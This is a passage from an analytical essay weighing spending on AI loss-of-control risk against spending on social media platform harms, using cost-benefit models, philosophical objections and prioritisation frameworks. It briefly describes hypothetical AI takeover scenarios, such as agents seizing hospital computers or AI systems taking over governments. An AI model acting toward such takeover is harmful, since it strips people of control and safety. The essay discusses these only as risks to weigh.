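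The result depends heavily on how much the measures are assumed to cut the risk. Shulman and Thornley defend their assumption by asking readers to imagine thousands of worlds that fit everything known about this one. They think it plausible that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 of every 1,000. This makes the assumption easier to picture but adds no evidence for it. With their other inputs unchanged, a package that cost the full $400 billion would fail the cost-benefit test if it cut the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points.

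They chose those other inputs to be conservative. With a cut of 0.5 points, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, they estimate benefits of more than 20 times the cost. The result also depends on the unit, because when they value healthy life years at $100,000 each instead of lives at $7 million, the 0.1-point cut is worth $412 billion, which barely covers the cost.

The calculation supports spending on AI less strongly than it may appear to. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost, and most of the rest would go on preventing pandemics. Shulman and Thornley argue that the pandemic measures would be worth their cost even if they only made outbreaks like COVID-19 less likely, and governments have some idea how often those happen. There is no similar record for AI catastrophes. But the AI measures are cheap. By the same formula, spending $10 billion on them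 would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

### Jones's share of national income

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks what share of its income a country should spend each year on making AI safer. He starts from COVID-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of the people it threatened. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous. He doesn't claim 4% was the right amount.

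In his model, people spend on safety until another dollar would buy only a dollar's worth of it. If *s* is the share of income they spend, the result is:

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when people spend 1% more. The value of life is the value of a person's remaining years divided by what an average person consumes in a year. If the remaining years are worth $10 million and yearly consumption is $56,000, the value of life is about 180. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%, so people should spend a little under 2% of their income. In slides for a July 2025 meeting, Jones reached the same 1.8% with a risk ten times lower and an effectiveness ten times higher.

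That is only a rough calculation, because effectiveness and risk both change as people spend more. In the full model, Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction after ten years and that spending could remove up to half of that risk. He also assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to about 0.67%.

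Few governments would consider spending so much. Modest changes to the inputs also make a large difference. If spending removes only a fifth of the risk instead of half, the figure falls to 5.9%. If it removes only a tenth, the best amount is zero, because even the first dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth of safety. The best amount is also zero if the initial risk is 0.1%. Halving the value of life lowers the figure only to 8.3%.

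Effectiveness and the risk itself are therefore the most important inputs, and nobody has good data on effectiveness. Growiec and Prettner avoid the problem by comparing risky AI with AI that is certain to be safe. They conclude that people should give up at least 10% of consumption every year even if the risk is as low as Yann LeCun believes. But their comparison assumes that the money removes all the risk, which no safety researcher promises.

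Because Jones is uncertain about the inputs, he runs the model 10 million times, drawing them at random from ranges he chose. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in a third. For the United States, 1% is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026). Gilson quotes Jones as saying that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

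These averages depend on the ranges. Jones drew the risk evenly from 0% to 2%, so it was below 0.1% in only one run out of twenty. A superforecaster would put it below 0.1% in most runs. When Jones widened the range to 10%, as more worried researchers might prefer, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP.

A similar calculation would justify spending on platforms. If a British user really loses 0.1 points a year, that loss is worth £1,300 at the Treasury's rate. Removing 1% of it would be worth £13 per user every year, or £13 million for every million users. Spending on either harm can therefore pass a cost-benefit test, but that doesn't show which should get the money first.

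### Is extinction eight billion separate deaths?

The worked example, Shulman and Thornley's formula and Jones's model all treat extinction as the sum of many individual deaths. Chevalier replied to Jones that governments don't act as if they believed this, and tested the point with spending on asteroids. She estimates that the United States has spent about $3 billion on finding and deflecting them, and that this cut the chance of its population being wiped out within ten years by about 12 in a million. With 340 million Americans, that saves roughly 4,000 lives in expectation, at about $0.75 million each. Jones's model values each of those lives at $7.5 million, after reducing the $10 million to allow for the ten years before the catastrophe.

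If $0.75 million were the right value, the best amount to spend in Jones's baseline would be zero, and Shulman and Thornley's package would be worth only about $69 billion. In the worked example, using a tenth of the value per death would make the expected loss from AI smaller than the loss from platforms.

But low spending on asteroids may be a mistake. Chevalier notes that only 9% of Americans in a 2023 survey thought NASA should not defend the planet against asteroids, and that voters may find very small probabilities hard to judge. Governments can also leave the job to others, since a country that pays nothing is still protected if the United States deflects an asteroid. All of this applies to AI too, and a country that slows its AI development may lose business to one that doesn't.

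In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari questions whether governments can treat spending on safety as separate from the pace of AI development. Many proposals for making AI safer would also slow its development, delaying new medicines and economic growth. The loss from that delay could be far larger than a research budget. A rule limiting teenagers' time on Instagram would also have costs beyond the regulator's budget, but most of them would fall on Meta and its advertisers.

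## Objections to weighing by expected value

A reader could accept every number in the worked example and still reject the way it combines them. The example counts only people alive today, multiplies each loss by its probability, and adds up losses of every size across billions of people. Philosophers have criticized each of these steps, and their objections don't all favor the same side.

### People who don't exist yet

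Longtermists would object that the example leaves out future generations, who are almost everyone who matters. Suppose humanity would otherwise survive for another million centuries, with 8 billion people alive at any time and each year of life worth 5 points, as before. One century of human life would be worth 4,000 billion WELLBYs, and extinction would destroy a million times as much. The platform loss would stay at 3 billion WELLBYs, unless platforms did damage that lasted for centuries. The break-even probability would fall from 1 in 530 per decade to about 1 in 1.3 billion.

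People who hold a person-affecting view would leave future generations out of the expected-value calculation. They think an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist have no lives that could go worse. Thorstad lists this view among the reasons for denying that a future without humans would be a catastrophe.

The view fits some cases well. If a couple decide not to have a child who would probably have been happy, few people think they have harmed anyone. But suppose a couple know that any child they had would live briefly and in agony. Most people think it would be wrong to have the child, for the child's own sake, even though she wouldn't otherwise exist. It is hard to explain why the misery of a possible life should count if its happiness doesn't.

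Loss of control could still be a terrible harm on this view, which only takes the comparison back to the worked example.

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* challenges longtermists without denying that future people count. He argues against combining two beliefs that often go together: that existential risk is very high, say 20% a century, and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. His simplest model, which he takes from the philosopher Toby Ord, gives every century of human life the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is:

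*v* × (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

The future is worth 999 centuries of human life if the risk is 0.1% per century, but only four if the risk is 20%.

Now suppose someone halves the risk for this century alone. If the risk was 20%, humanity's chance of surviving the century rises by 10 percentage points. Survival is worth five centuries of human life (this one and the expected four after it), so the reduction is worth half a century. If the risk was 2%, the chance rises by only one point, but survival is worth 50 centuries, so the reduction is again worth half a century. The value is the same because halving a higher risk prevents more of it, but a higher risk also means a shorter expected future. On this model, even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century of human life.

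The table applies the model to the worked example.

| Who counts | Loss if the catastrophe were certain, billion WELLBYs | Break-even probability per decade |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 1,600 | 1 in 530 |
| Future people too, with a 20% risk of extinction every century | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Future people too, with a million centuries guaranteed | 4,000,000,000 | 1 in 1.3 billion |

Longtermists can reply that the danger is temporary. If the 20% risk lasts for two centuries and then falls to 0.1%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. But the same cut is worth only 2.8 centuries if the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, and 0.1 if it lasts fifty. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. The one who faces this for a weekend should do everything she can to survive, but the one who faces it for a year will almost certainly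 die whatever she does, so she might as well enjoy the days she has.

He doubts that the danger will pass quickly. Carl Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser, but neither explained in much detail how this would reduce the risk by so much. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's model, richer societies spend more on safety, but the danger comes from consumption, while most pessimists fear new technology. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but natural risks are a small part of the total. Ord puts all of them together at 1 in 10,000 this century, and the total risk at 1 in 6.

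However, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by managing the other risks. That possibility matters most here because some people who fear loss of control expect AI either to destroy humanity or to make it much safer. If they are right, the dangerous period might last only decades, and his argument would have little force against them. He also accepts that some work on existential risk may be worth its cost for the sake of people alive today.

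### The mugger's offer

Weighing by expected value also runs into trouble when a huge payoff has a tiny probability. In Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger claims to have magical powers and promises 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in return. Pascal puts the chance that he will deliver at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The expected gain is 100 happy days, against the one he would lose, so Pascal hands over the wallet. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the magic with realistic claims about the long-term future. A man in a pub asks for a pint, arguing that everyday actions have some minute chance of affecting the fate of humanity.

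Fanaticism is the view that any chance of a good enough outcome, however tiny, is better than a guaranteed modest benefit. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* describes a hypothetical donor with $2,000. She can prevent one death from malaria for certain, or pay for research with an almost nonexistent chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the distant future. If she maximizes expected value, she pays for the research and lets the person die.

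*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9% of the time, which seems a good trade. He keeps offering new trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the ticket has less than one chance in a billion trillion of working. Most people think the person shouldn't accept all these trades, but it is hard to find a good rule for when to stop.

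The dying person could have stopped trading at some point, but only by refusing ten times as much life to avoid a trivial increase in risk. Anyone who accepts every trade but thinks the last ticket is worse than the first has to say that a series of improvements can make things worse. Wilkinson concludes that fanaticism is more plausible than the alternatives.

Price answered this worry by pointing out that the probabilities experts give for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny. Surgeons warn patients about even a 1% risk, and some patients refuse an operation because of it.

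A funder needs to know how likely her grant is to make a difference, and that chance can be tiny even when the risk is large. *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* illustrates this with a God who will toss a coin at the end of time to send everyone to heaven or hell. A stranger offers to rig the toss in everyone's favor in return for a wallet. The 50% risk of hell is no reason to believe the stranger.

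In the worked example, $1 billion lowered the risk from 1% to 0.999%, giving it a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. If smaller sums reduced the risk proportionally, a $1 million grant would have a 1 in 100 million chance. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* suggests that nobody should object to an argument as Pascal's mugging when the chance is at least one in a million. For example, pilots sensibly rehearse for engine failure, even though jet engines fail only about once in 400,000 flight hours and those failures hardly ever cause a fatal crash. The $1 billion program meets the one-in-a-million threshold, but the $1 million grant does not.

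That is odd, because a thousand such grants make up the program. *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either* points out that any cut-off could lead one person to refuse a project that a group of 100 should accept. *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (Kosonen, 2023) argues that people should consider their collective chance of preventing extinction instead of their individual chances.

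This is a good reply as long as the effects of the grants add up. If every team relies on the same mistaken idea about how to control AI, a thousand grants will achieve no more than one.

Some work on platform harms is also a long shot. Hiring one more Burmese-speaking moderator, for example, has only a small chance of preventing a massacre. But a regulator who checks advertisers has a good chance of preventing some fraud, so a funder who distrusts long shots will find more to support in work on platform harms than in work on advanced AI.

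### When nobody knows the odds

A reader replying to *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* proposed that how well a probability is supported matters more than its size. He would trust a one-in-a-trillion chance of a telescope preventing extinction if astronomers had good records to support it, but he would distrust a larger figure that somebody had made up.

The economist Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that people treat these two kinds of probability differently. One urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Most people choose the first urn when offered $100 for drawing a red ball, and choose it again when offered $100 for a black one. No estimate of the mixture justifies both choices, because the second urn can't contain fewer than 50 red balls and also fewer than 50 black ones. Avoiding a bet because its probabilities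 are unknown is called ambiguity aversion.

The statistician Howard Raiffa replied that people can toss a coin to choose which color to bet on before drawing from the second urn. Their chance of winning is then exactly 50%, whatever the mixture. This is a clever argument against fearing the second urn, but it doesn't help a government, because a coin toss can't determine whether advanced AI will be dangerous.

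It may seem that an ambiguity-averse funder should choose platforms, because she knows more about them. Economists often assume that such a person judges each option by the worst probabilities she considers possible. Suppose she thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is between 0.1% and 5%. Spending $1 billion on platforms would save 30 million WELLBYs, as in the example.

A funder who plans for the worst case she considers possible will choose the platform work if she thinks the AI work might achieve nothing. But she will choose the AI work if she is sure it would remove at least 0.05% of the risk, because her worst case is a 5% chance of catastrophe, and the work would then save 40 million WELLBYs. At the example's 1% chance, it would save only 8 million, and she would choose the platform work. So she is more willing to fund AI safety when she is unsure how large the danger is, but less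 willing when she is unsure whether the work would help.

Someone who follows maximin ignores probabilities and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule can't help a foundation choose between the two grants, because everyone might die whichever one it funds. It would favor a ban on advanced AI only if the ban ruled out extinction, but humanity might still die out in a pandemic that advanced AI could have stopped.

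John Rawls, who used maximin to choose principles of justice, thought it made sense only under special conditions. One is that people care little about what they could gain above a guaranteed minimum. A cancer patient waiting for a drug that AI might help discover cares a great deal about such gains.

Precaution is a more moderate idea. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where serious or irreversible damage threatens the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A similar rule for AI would favor acting now against loss of control, which might be irreversible. But it would also favor limiting teenagers' use of Instagram before Jonathan Haidt and Candice Odgers settle their dispute, because teenagers cannot relive their adolescence.

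Precaution can also be a reason to reject the remedies. A ban on social media might isolate a lonely fifteen-year-old, and a ban on advanced AI might delay new medicines. For this reason, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. A weaker version is still useful against a company that demands proof of harm before it changes anything, but a government can't use it to decide which of two uncertain dangers to deal with first.

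### Adding up slight harms

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines that equipment in a television station's transmitter room has fallen on a technician's arm, and he is getting extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. If they wait an hour until the match is over, his injury won't get any worse, but the shocks will continue. Scanlon thinks they should free him immediately, however many people are watching, because he doesn't think the viewers' small losses can add up to something worse than the technician's hour of pain.

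Scanlon argues that preventing slight losses, however many people suffer them, would not justify leaving one person to die. Anyone who agrees should distrust the worked example's total of 3 billion WELLBYs lost to platforms, because it is a sum of such losses.

Scanlon's objection doesn't apply to the worst platform harms. A girl who kills herself after months of posts about self-harm loses as much as anyone can, and so did the Rohingya whom soldiers murdered. The objection also wouldn't apply to any serious losses hidden in the average of 0.1 points. That average would be the same if 100 million people lost 3 points each and everyone else lost nothing.

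If only deaths count, though, AI is a much larger problem in the example. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and nobody expects platforms to cause close to that many in a decade.

This assumes that people's claims depend on what finally happens to them. Some philosophers think claims should depend on each person's prospects beforehand. In the example, spending $1 billion on AI lowers everyone's risk of death by 1 in 100,000, which is worth 0.002 WELLBYs each. A teenager who is already close to suicide could gain far more from a change to her feed, so her claim would come first.

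However, judging by prospects has the troubling consequence that nobody may have more than a slight complaint even when somebody is certain to die. Suppose a factory's fumes are certain to kill one of its million neighbors, but nobody knows which one. Each neighbor's risk is one in a million, so each has only a slight complaint.

Refusing ever to add up slight harms also conflicts with ordinary policy. Alastair Norcross, another philosopher, points out that a lower speed limit would save lives, yet most people think a government may keep the higher one so that millions of drivers arrive a little sooner. Many philosophers prefer a compromise in which smaller harms add up only if they are serious enough compared with the largest harm at stake. If enough people lost a leg, that could then outweigh a death, but no number of interrupted football matches could. On this view, severe depression among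 Instagram users would probably count when weighed against deaths from AI, while slightly lower moods would not.

### What the scale leaves out

Suppose a man loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, and she never finds out. She has lost no WELLBYs, but he has still wronged her.

If Evan Hubinger's estimate is roughly right, AI companies are taking a similar gamble with everyone's lives, including those of people in countries with no influence over American companies. On the WELLBY scale, a 1% risk imposed by a company counts the same as a 1% risk from an asteroid. Someone who thinks people have a right not to be gambled with has an extra reason to restrain the companies, even if the catastrophe never happens.

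Platforms also violate rights. A company that leaks a woman's private messages wrongs her even if the combined enjoyment of a million readers outweighs her suffering. But her claim is against the company, so it doesn't settle which problem should get the government money left for dangers that no company will pay to prevent.

The scale also leaves out who bears each harm. The Rohingya suffered the worst of the harm Facebook contributed to in Myanmar, while shareholders got the profits and users elsewhere got most of the pleasure. Economists can correct for some of this by giving extra weight to people who are badly off, for example by counting one point lost by someone at 3 out of 10 as much as two points lost by someone at 7. That would make platform harms to poor or unhappy people count for more.

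Extinction would kill everyone, but some people would lose more than others. A child would lose perhaps 70 years of life and a woman of 85 only a few. She might also gain the most from rapid AI progress, if it produced a treatment for her illness in time. The harm from a milder loss of control would be even more unequal, because an attack that disabled hospitals would mostly kill people who were already ill, and poor countries would probably take longest to recover.

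People also value governing themselves. Suppose AI systems took over every government, ran the world competently and raised average life satisfaction from 7 to 8. Many people would refuse this if they had a choice, as they would refuse to be ruled by a kind and clever king. Self-government is also at stake with platforms, since a few companies decide what billions of voters see. But voters can still elect a government that regulates those companies.

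Some philosophers conclude that goods like these have no common scale. Two options are incommensurable in this sense if neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good either. For example, an official compares a rule that would spare 1,000 teenagers severe depression with one that would protect citizens' control over AI in government, and she can't say that either is better. Then she learns that the first rule would spare 1,001 teenagers. If the two rules had been equally good, sparing one more teenager would make the first one better, but she finds the choice just as hard.

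The person signing the budget may simply be unsure which option is better because the options are complicated. Either way, she has to decide. If she refuses, the money stays unspent and both groups lose. She can at least reject any plan that does less than another for both teenagers and self-government. Beyond that, she has to make a judgment, which implies a rate of exchange between the two goods. Because she is judging that rate rather than discovering it, she should state it openly and let the people affected argue with it.

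### Which side the objections help

A person-affecting view strengthens the case for dealing with platforms first, as does Thorstad's argument if the danger will last for many centuries. Both remove most of the weight that longtermists give to extinction, though 8 billion lives would still be at stake. Distrust of long shots and untested remedies also strengthens the case.

Two objections to weighing by expected value strengthen the case for dealing with loss of control first. One is that slight harms shouldn't be added up, which would remove most of the total harm attributed to platforms. The other is that companies wrong people by gambling with their lives. Ambiguity aversion also strengthens the case when people are unsure about the danger but confident that the work would help. Precaution and incommensurability favor neither side, and maximin doesn't favor either of two grants if both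 leave some chance of extinction.

A critic of expected value can't use only the objections that suit her. If she rejects longtermism because it lets huge numbers of possible people outweigh everything else, she should also explain why slightly lower moods among billions of people may outweigh a death.

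## From the size of a problem to its priority

Almost two-thirds of the world's ill health results from ageing in some way, according to 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. Few research institutes try to prevent ageing, partly because many scientists think it would be extremely hard. A health minister who spent her whole budget on ageing because it is the biggest problem would probably do less good than one who vaccinated children against measles.

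Likewise, AI was the larger problem in the worked example, but spending the next billion dollars on platforms did more good. To set priorities, a funder also has to know what other people are already doing and whether anyone has a good idea of what to do next. Funders and governments have several methods for combining this information with the size of a problem.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

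80,000 Hours' framework, which originated at the foundation Coefficient Giving, divides the good that an extra dollar does into three factors. Importance is the good that comes from solving a given share of the problem. Tractability is the share of the problem that would be solved by increasing the resources for it by a given percentage. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more dollar would increase those resources. Another $1 million is a 10% increase for a problem that already receives $10 million a year, but only a 0.1% increase for one that receives $1 billion.

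Multiplying the factors gives:

(good done ÷ share solved) × (share solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar

"Share solved" and "% increase in resources" each appear once above a division sign and once below, so they cancel.

About 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, by 80,000 Hours' count, but funding is growing quickly. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main charitable funders, whose donations add up to about $0.57 billion in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. Many of the figures are best guesses, and the totals count some money twice because one funder gives it to another. More than half of the 2026 total comes from the foundation Coefficient Giving. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $352 million to AI safety, security and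 training in August alone, about as much as in all of 2025. These totals leave out what governments and AI companies spend on their own safety research.

Nobody has a similar list for platforms, but the European Commission publishes what it spends on enforcing the Digital Services Act. Its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) puts the cost at €46.1 million (roughly $50 million) in 2025. The work funded by platforms' fees took the equivalent of about 138 full-time staff, who supervised 22 platforms and two search engines.

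The table applies the formula to yearly versions of the harms in the worked example. For both problems, it uses a guess that doubling the money spent would remove 1% of the harm.

| Problem and spending counted | Yearly harm, million WELLBYs | Harm removed by doubling the money, million WELLBYs | Yearly spending | Cost per WELLBY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control, 2026 donations | 1,600 | 16 | $1.85 billion | $116 |
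| Loss of control, 2025 donations | 1,600 | 16 | $0.57 billion | $36 |
| Platforms worldwide, EU enforcement | 300 | 3 | $50 million | $17 |
| Platforms in the EU, EU enforcement | 30 | 0.3 | $50 million | $167 |

The third row compares harm to platform users everywhere with the budget of one European regulator, which makes platforms look like much the better buy. 80,000 Hours warns that defining a problem one way to measure its size and another way to measure its neglectedness will distort the result. The fourth row counts only the harm to EU users, assuming they are a tenth of the total, and platforms then cost more per WELLBY than AI. Adding what national regulators and the platforms themselves spend on safety would raise the cost further.

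80,000 Hours usually turns the factors into scores, where two extra points mean ten times as much good per dollar. It treats a difference of three points or less as a close call. The best and worst rows of the table differ by a factor of ten, or two points, so by this standard no row clearly beats another.

### Problems with the formula

Anyone who knew all three factors would already know how much good a dollar does and wouldn't need to split the answer into parts. *Evaluation Frameworks* describes the factors as a proxy for the effect of extra work, which is what a funder wants to know. 80,000 Hours agrees that people should compare costs and results directly when they have good data. It designed the framework for work such as political advocacy and original research, where good data is usually lacking. A regulator testing a new rule for advertisers could therefore skip the formula, while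 a funder of AI safety research might still find it useful.

Tractability is the hardest factor to estimate. The Commission's accounts give one reason to doubt that more money would help platform users quickly. According to Euronews (2025), the Commission charged the largest platforms €58.2 million in fees to pay for its work in 2025. It spent only €42.6 million of this, mainly because it hired later than planned and its other costs were lower than expected. An extra million euros would have made little difference that year. The Commission did open four formal proceedings in 2025 and impose its first fine under the Act, but this enforcement activity doesn't establish that users are better off.

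AI safety may have the same difficulty. 80,000 Hours counts 1,000 people in the field, so if funders do give $1.85 billion in 2026, that is nearly $2 million per person. Some of the money will pay for computers, or for people in security and policy whom 80,000 Hours left out. But if the field is short of good researchers, a graduate who joins it may add more than a donor does, and a formula that combines people and money into one number would not show this.

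*Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives too much weight to how few resources a problem receives. The usual reason for favoring a neglected problem is that people take the best opportunities first, so later dollars do less good. This isn't always true. If it takes ten engineers to find out whether Instagram is hiding something in its ranking system, the first five may find nothing, and adding the next five may make the audit worthwhile.

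Neglectedness can also change quickly. Donations for AI safety roughly tripled in a year, which roughly tripled the cost per WELLBY in the table without any change in the danger. Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects new AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. If 5% of that went to AI safety, it would more than double the 2026 total. If AI shares collapsed, much of the money might never arrive. A student choosing a career should therefore give more weight to how much funding a problem is likely to have in ten years than to how much it has today.

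### Asking experts and citizens to rank the risks

Governments have also asked groups of people to rank different kinds of risk. In 1987, the US Environmental Protection Agency published *Unfinished Business*, in which about 75 of its managers and experts compared 31 environmental problems. They ranked the problems separately for cancer, other illnesses, damage to nature, and damage to things such as buildings and crops. They often lacked data and used their own judgment instead.

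The results were embarrassing for the agency. Its experts thought indoor radon, a natural radioactive gas, was among the worst causes of cancer, but the agency had done little about it and was putting far more effort into hazardous waste sites, which worried the public more than they worried the experts.

A group that compared platforms with advanced AI in this way would probably put platforms first for fraud and teenage misery, and AI first for possible deaths. The EPA's experts never merged their four lists, so a government couldn't use their method to decide which of these rankings to base its budget on. They also ranked problems by the harm that remained under existing rules, without considering how easily anyone could reduce it, so a problem could come top even if nothing more could usefully be done about it.

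Experts may also care about different things from the people they are protecting. In 2001, H. Keith Florig, Granger Morgan and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published a method for ranking risks that is meant to address this. Researchers first decide which features of a risk matter, such as how many people it might kill, how well scientists understand it and whether people can avoid it. They then write a short summary of each risk, covering the same features in the same order. Each participant ranks the risks twice, once by overall impression and once by weighting the features, and looks at why the two rankings differ. Participants then discuss the risks in small groups before revising their individual rankings.

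The researchers tested the method on 218 risk managers, who ranked the dangers facing pupils at an imaginary school, including bus accidents, food poisoning and lightning. The two kinds of ranking were fairly consistent, and different groups produced similar lists even when they disagreed about which features mattered most.

But a school has accident statistics, and if a panel of citizens compared TikTok with loss of control, someone would have to put the chance of an AI catastrophe in the summary without any. The superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 would make it look like a remote danger, while Evan Hubinger's 10% within ten years would probably put it at the top of most lists. The citizens are the right people to say how much more they fear a permanent loss than a temporary one, but they can't discover which probability is correct. A fair summary would give both, and the panel might then produce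 two rankings.

### Risk registers and scorecards

The UK government publishes a National Risk Register to help people prepare for emergencies. For each acute risk, such as a terrorist attack or a flood, officials describe a reasonable worst case and score its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. Chronic risks do their damage gradually and continuously, and officials treat them separately, without these scores. The 2023 edition lists AI as a chronic risk and mentions an increase in misinformation as a possible effect. In 2025 the government published a separate analysis of chronic risks.

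Most platform harms are chronic by this definition, since teenage depression and political hostility build up over years. Loss of control could be acute, if a swarm of agents took over hospital computers, or chronic, if people slowly lost their influence to AI. If officials list AI only as a chronic risk, nobody has to plan for an emergency like the hospital takeover.

The register's scores are also a poor guide to how much to spend on preventing extinction. The highest impact score starts at just over 1,000 deaths, so a disaster that killed 2,000 people and one that killed everyone would both get a 5. The lowest likelihood score covers every probability below 0.2%, including the break-even probability in the worked example and probabilities a thousand times smaller. Because extinction would leave no survivors to treat, this scoring still makes sense for officials deciding how many hospital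 beds to keep ready.

Multi-criteria analysis combines several scores into a total. Officials choose the criteria, score each option on each one, and give the criteria weights that add up to 100%. They then multiply each score by its criterion's weight and add the results for each option. The scores in this table are invented.

| Criterion | Platform harms, score out of 10 | Loss of control, score out of 10 |
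|---|---|---|
| How likely the harm is | 9 | 2 |
| How severe it could be | 3 | 10 |
| How permanent it would be | 4 | 9 |
| How well known the remedies are | 7 | 3 |
| Total with equal weights | 5.75 | 6.00 |
| Total with 30% on likelihood and 20% on severity | 6.05 | 5.60 |

Loss of control ranks first with equal weights, but platforms rank first if the officials move just five percentage points of weight from severity to likelihood. Few people could say whether likelihood deserves 25% or 30%, so an official who wants a particular answer can easily find defensible weights that produce it.

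Adding the scores also gives strange results. Suppose everyone became certain that loss of control was impossible, and its likelihood score fell from 2 to 0. With equal weights, it would still score 5.5, almost as much as harms that are happening now, because it would keep all its points for severity and permanence. Expected value avoids this mistake because it multiplies severity by likelihood, so an impossible catastrophe gets a value of zero.

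The officials can reduce the first problem by asking what a difference in scores means in practice. For example, they can ask whether going from a 3 to a 10 on severity matters more than going from a 2 to a 9 on likelihood, rather than whether severity matters more in general. If a 10 means that everyone dies, most people would give severity far more than a quarter of the weight. The officials should also publish the result for several sets of weights. If the order keeps changing, they will at least have learned what they disagree about, which may be more useful than a total.

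### Dividing the budget

A funder can divide its money among several problems. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, described its approach in 2016 as worldview diversification. It identifies several sets of beliefs and values that it finds plausible, gives each a substantial share of the budget, and looks for the best projects by the standards of each. In 2026 it expects to give away about $2 billion. TNW reports that roughly half will go to proven global health charities. Coefficient Giving also expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety.

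A foundation could use the same approach. Suppose its board is torn between helping people whose suffering researchers have documented and saving the most lives in expectation. It might give $60 million to the best work on platforms and $40 million to the best work on AI. If later dollars in each field usually do less good than earlier ones, the foundation loses little by splitting the money, and it learns about both fields.

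The board still has to choose the 60 and the 40. If it sets the shares by how plausible it finds each view, it ignores how much is at stake if each view is right. A longtermist might think her view has only a 5% chance of being right, but that the work is a thousand times more valuable if it is. She would find it absurd to give her view only 5% of the money. But if the board also weighted the shares by the stakes, her view would get nearly all of it, which everyone else would find absurd.

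The research organisation Rethink Priorities has built a cross-cause model that lets users compare projects using their own assumptions. Clatterbuck (2024) explains in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk* that users choose how likely a project is to have any effect on existential risk, how likely the effect is to be good, how much worse things get if it backfires, and how much the future is worth. The model doesn't cover platforms. Its main comparison is with malaria bednets, for which the evidence is much better than for most work on feeds.

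The model's results depend mostly on how much $1 billion would reduce the risk. In surveys, researchers who work on existential risk typically estimate that an effective project would reduce it by 0.1 to 10 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) for that sum. In an analysis that counted only the next three generations or so, Clatterbuck's colleague Laura Duffy found that projects achieving less than about 1.5 basis points per billion dollars were roughly as cost-effective as bednets. Projects that reduced the risk by much more were 10 to 50 times as cost-effective as bednets.

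The worked example used 0.1 basis points, the bottom of that range. At 10 basis points, a billion dollars would do more than 50 times as much good on AI as on platforms. But the range is for projects that work. In one of Duffy's scenarios, a project has a 20% chance of making any difference, and if it does, a 55% chance that the difference is good. Suppose a good difference would cut the risk by 10 basis points and a bad one would raise it by the same amount. The expected cut is then 0.2 × (0.55 × 10 − 0.45 × 10), or 0.2 basis points, which removes almost all of AI's advantage over platforms.

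The value of the future can make an even bigger difference. Arvo Muñoz Morán, another colleague, found that it is 110 million times greater if the danger soon passes and civilization then grows extremely fast than if risk and value stay constant. A user can learn from the model what follows from her assumptions, but the range is too wide to help her much in deciding what to fund. She also can't use the model alone to divide a budget. Someone who maximizes expected value would give everything to the best project until its returns fell. Clatterbuck reports that people who dislike risk might favor either existential-risk work or global health, depending on which kind of risk they dislike.

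Rethink Priorities' moral parliament does divide budgets. Clatterbuck lists versions of it for farmed animals, bioethics and several other subjects. The user gives seats to different moral views according to how plausible she finds them, and chooses a rule for reaching a decision. Suppose a user with $10 million gives 40 seats to delegates who would help present victims, 35 to delegates who would save the most lives in expectation, and 25 to delegates who want to audit technology companies. If the last group couldn't fund audits, they would fund work on AI over work on platforms.

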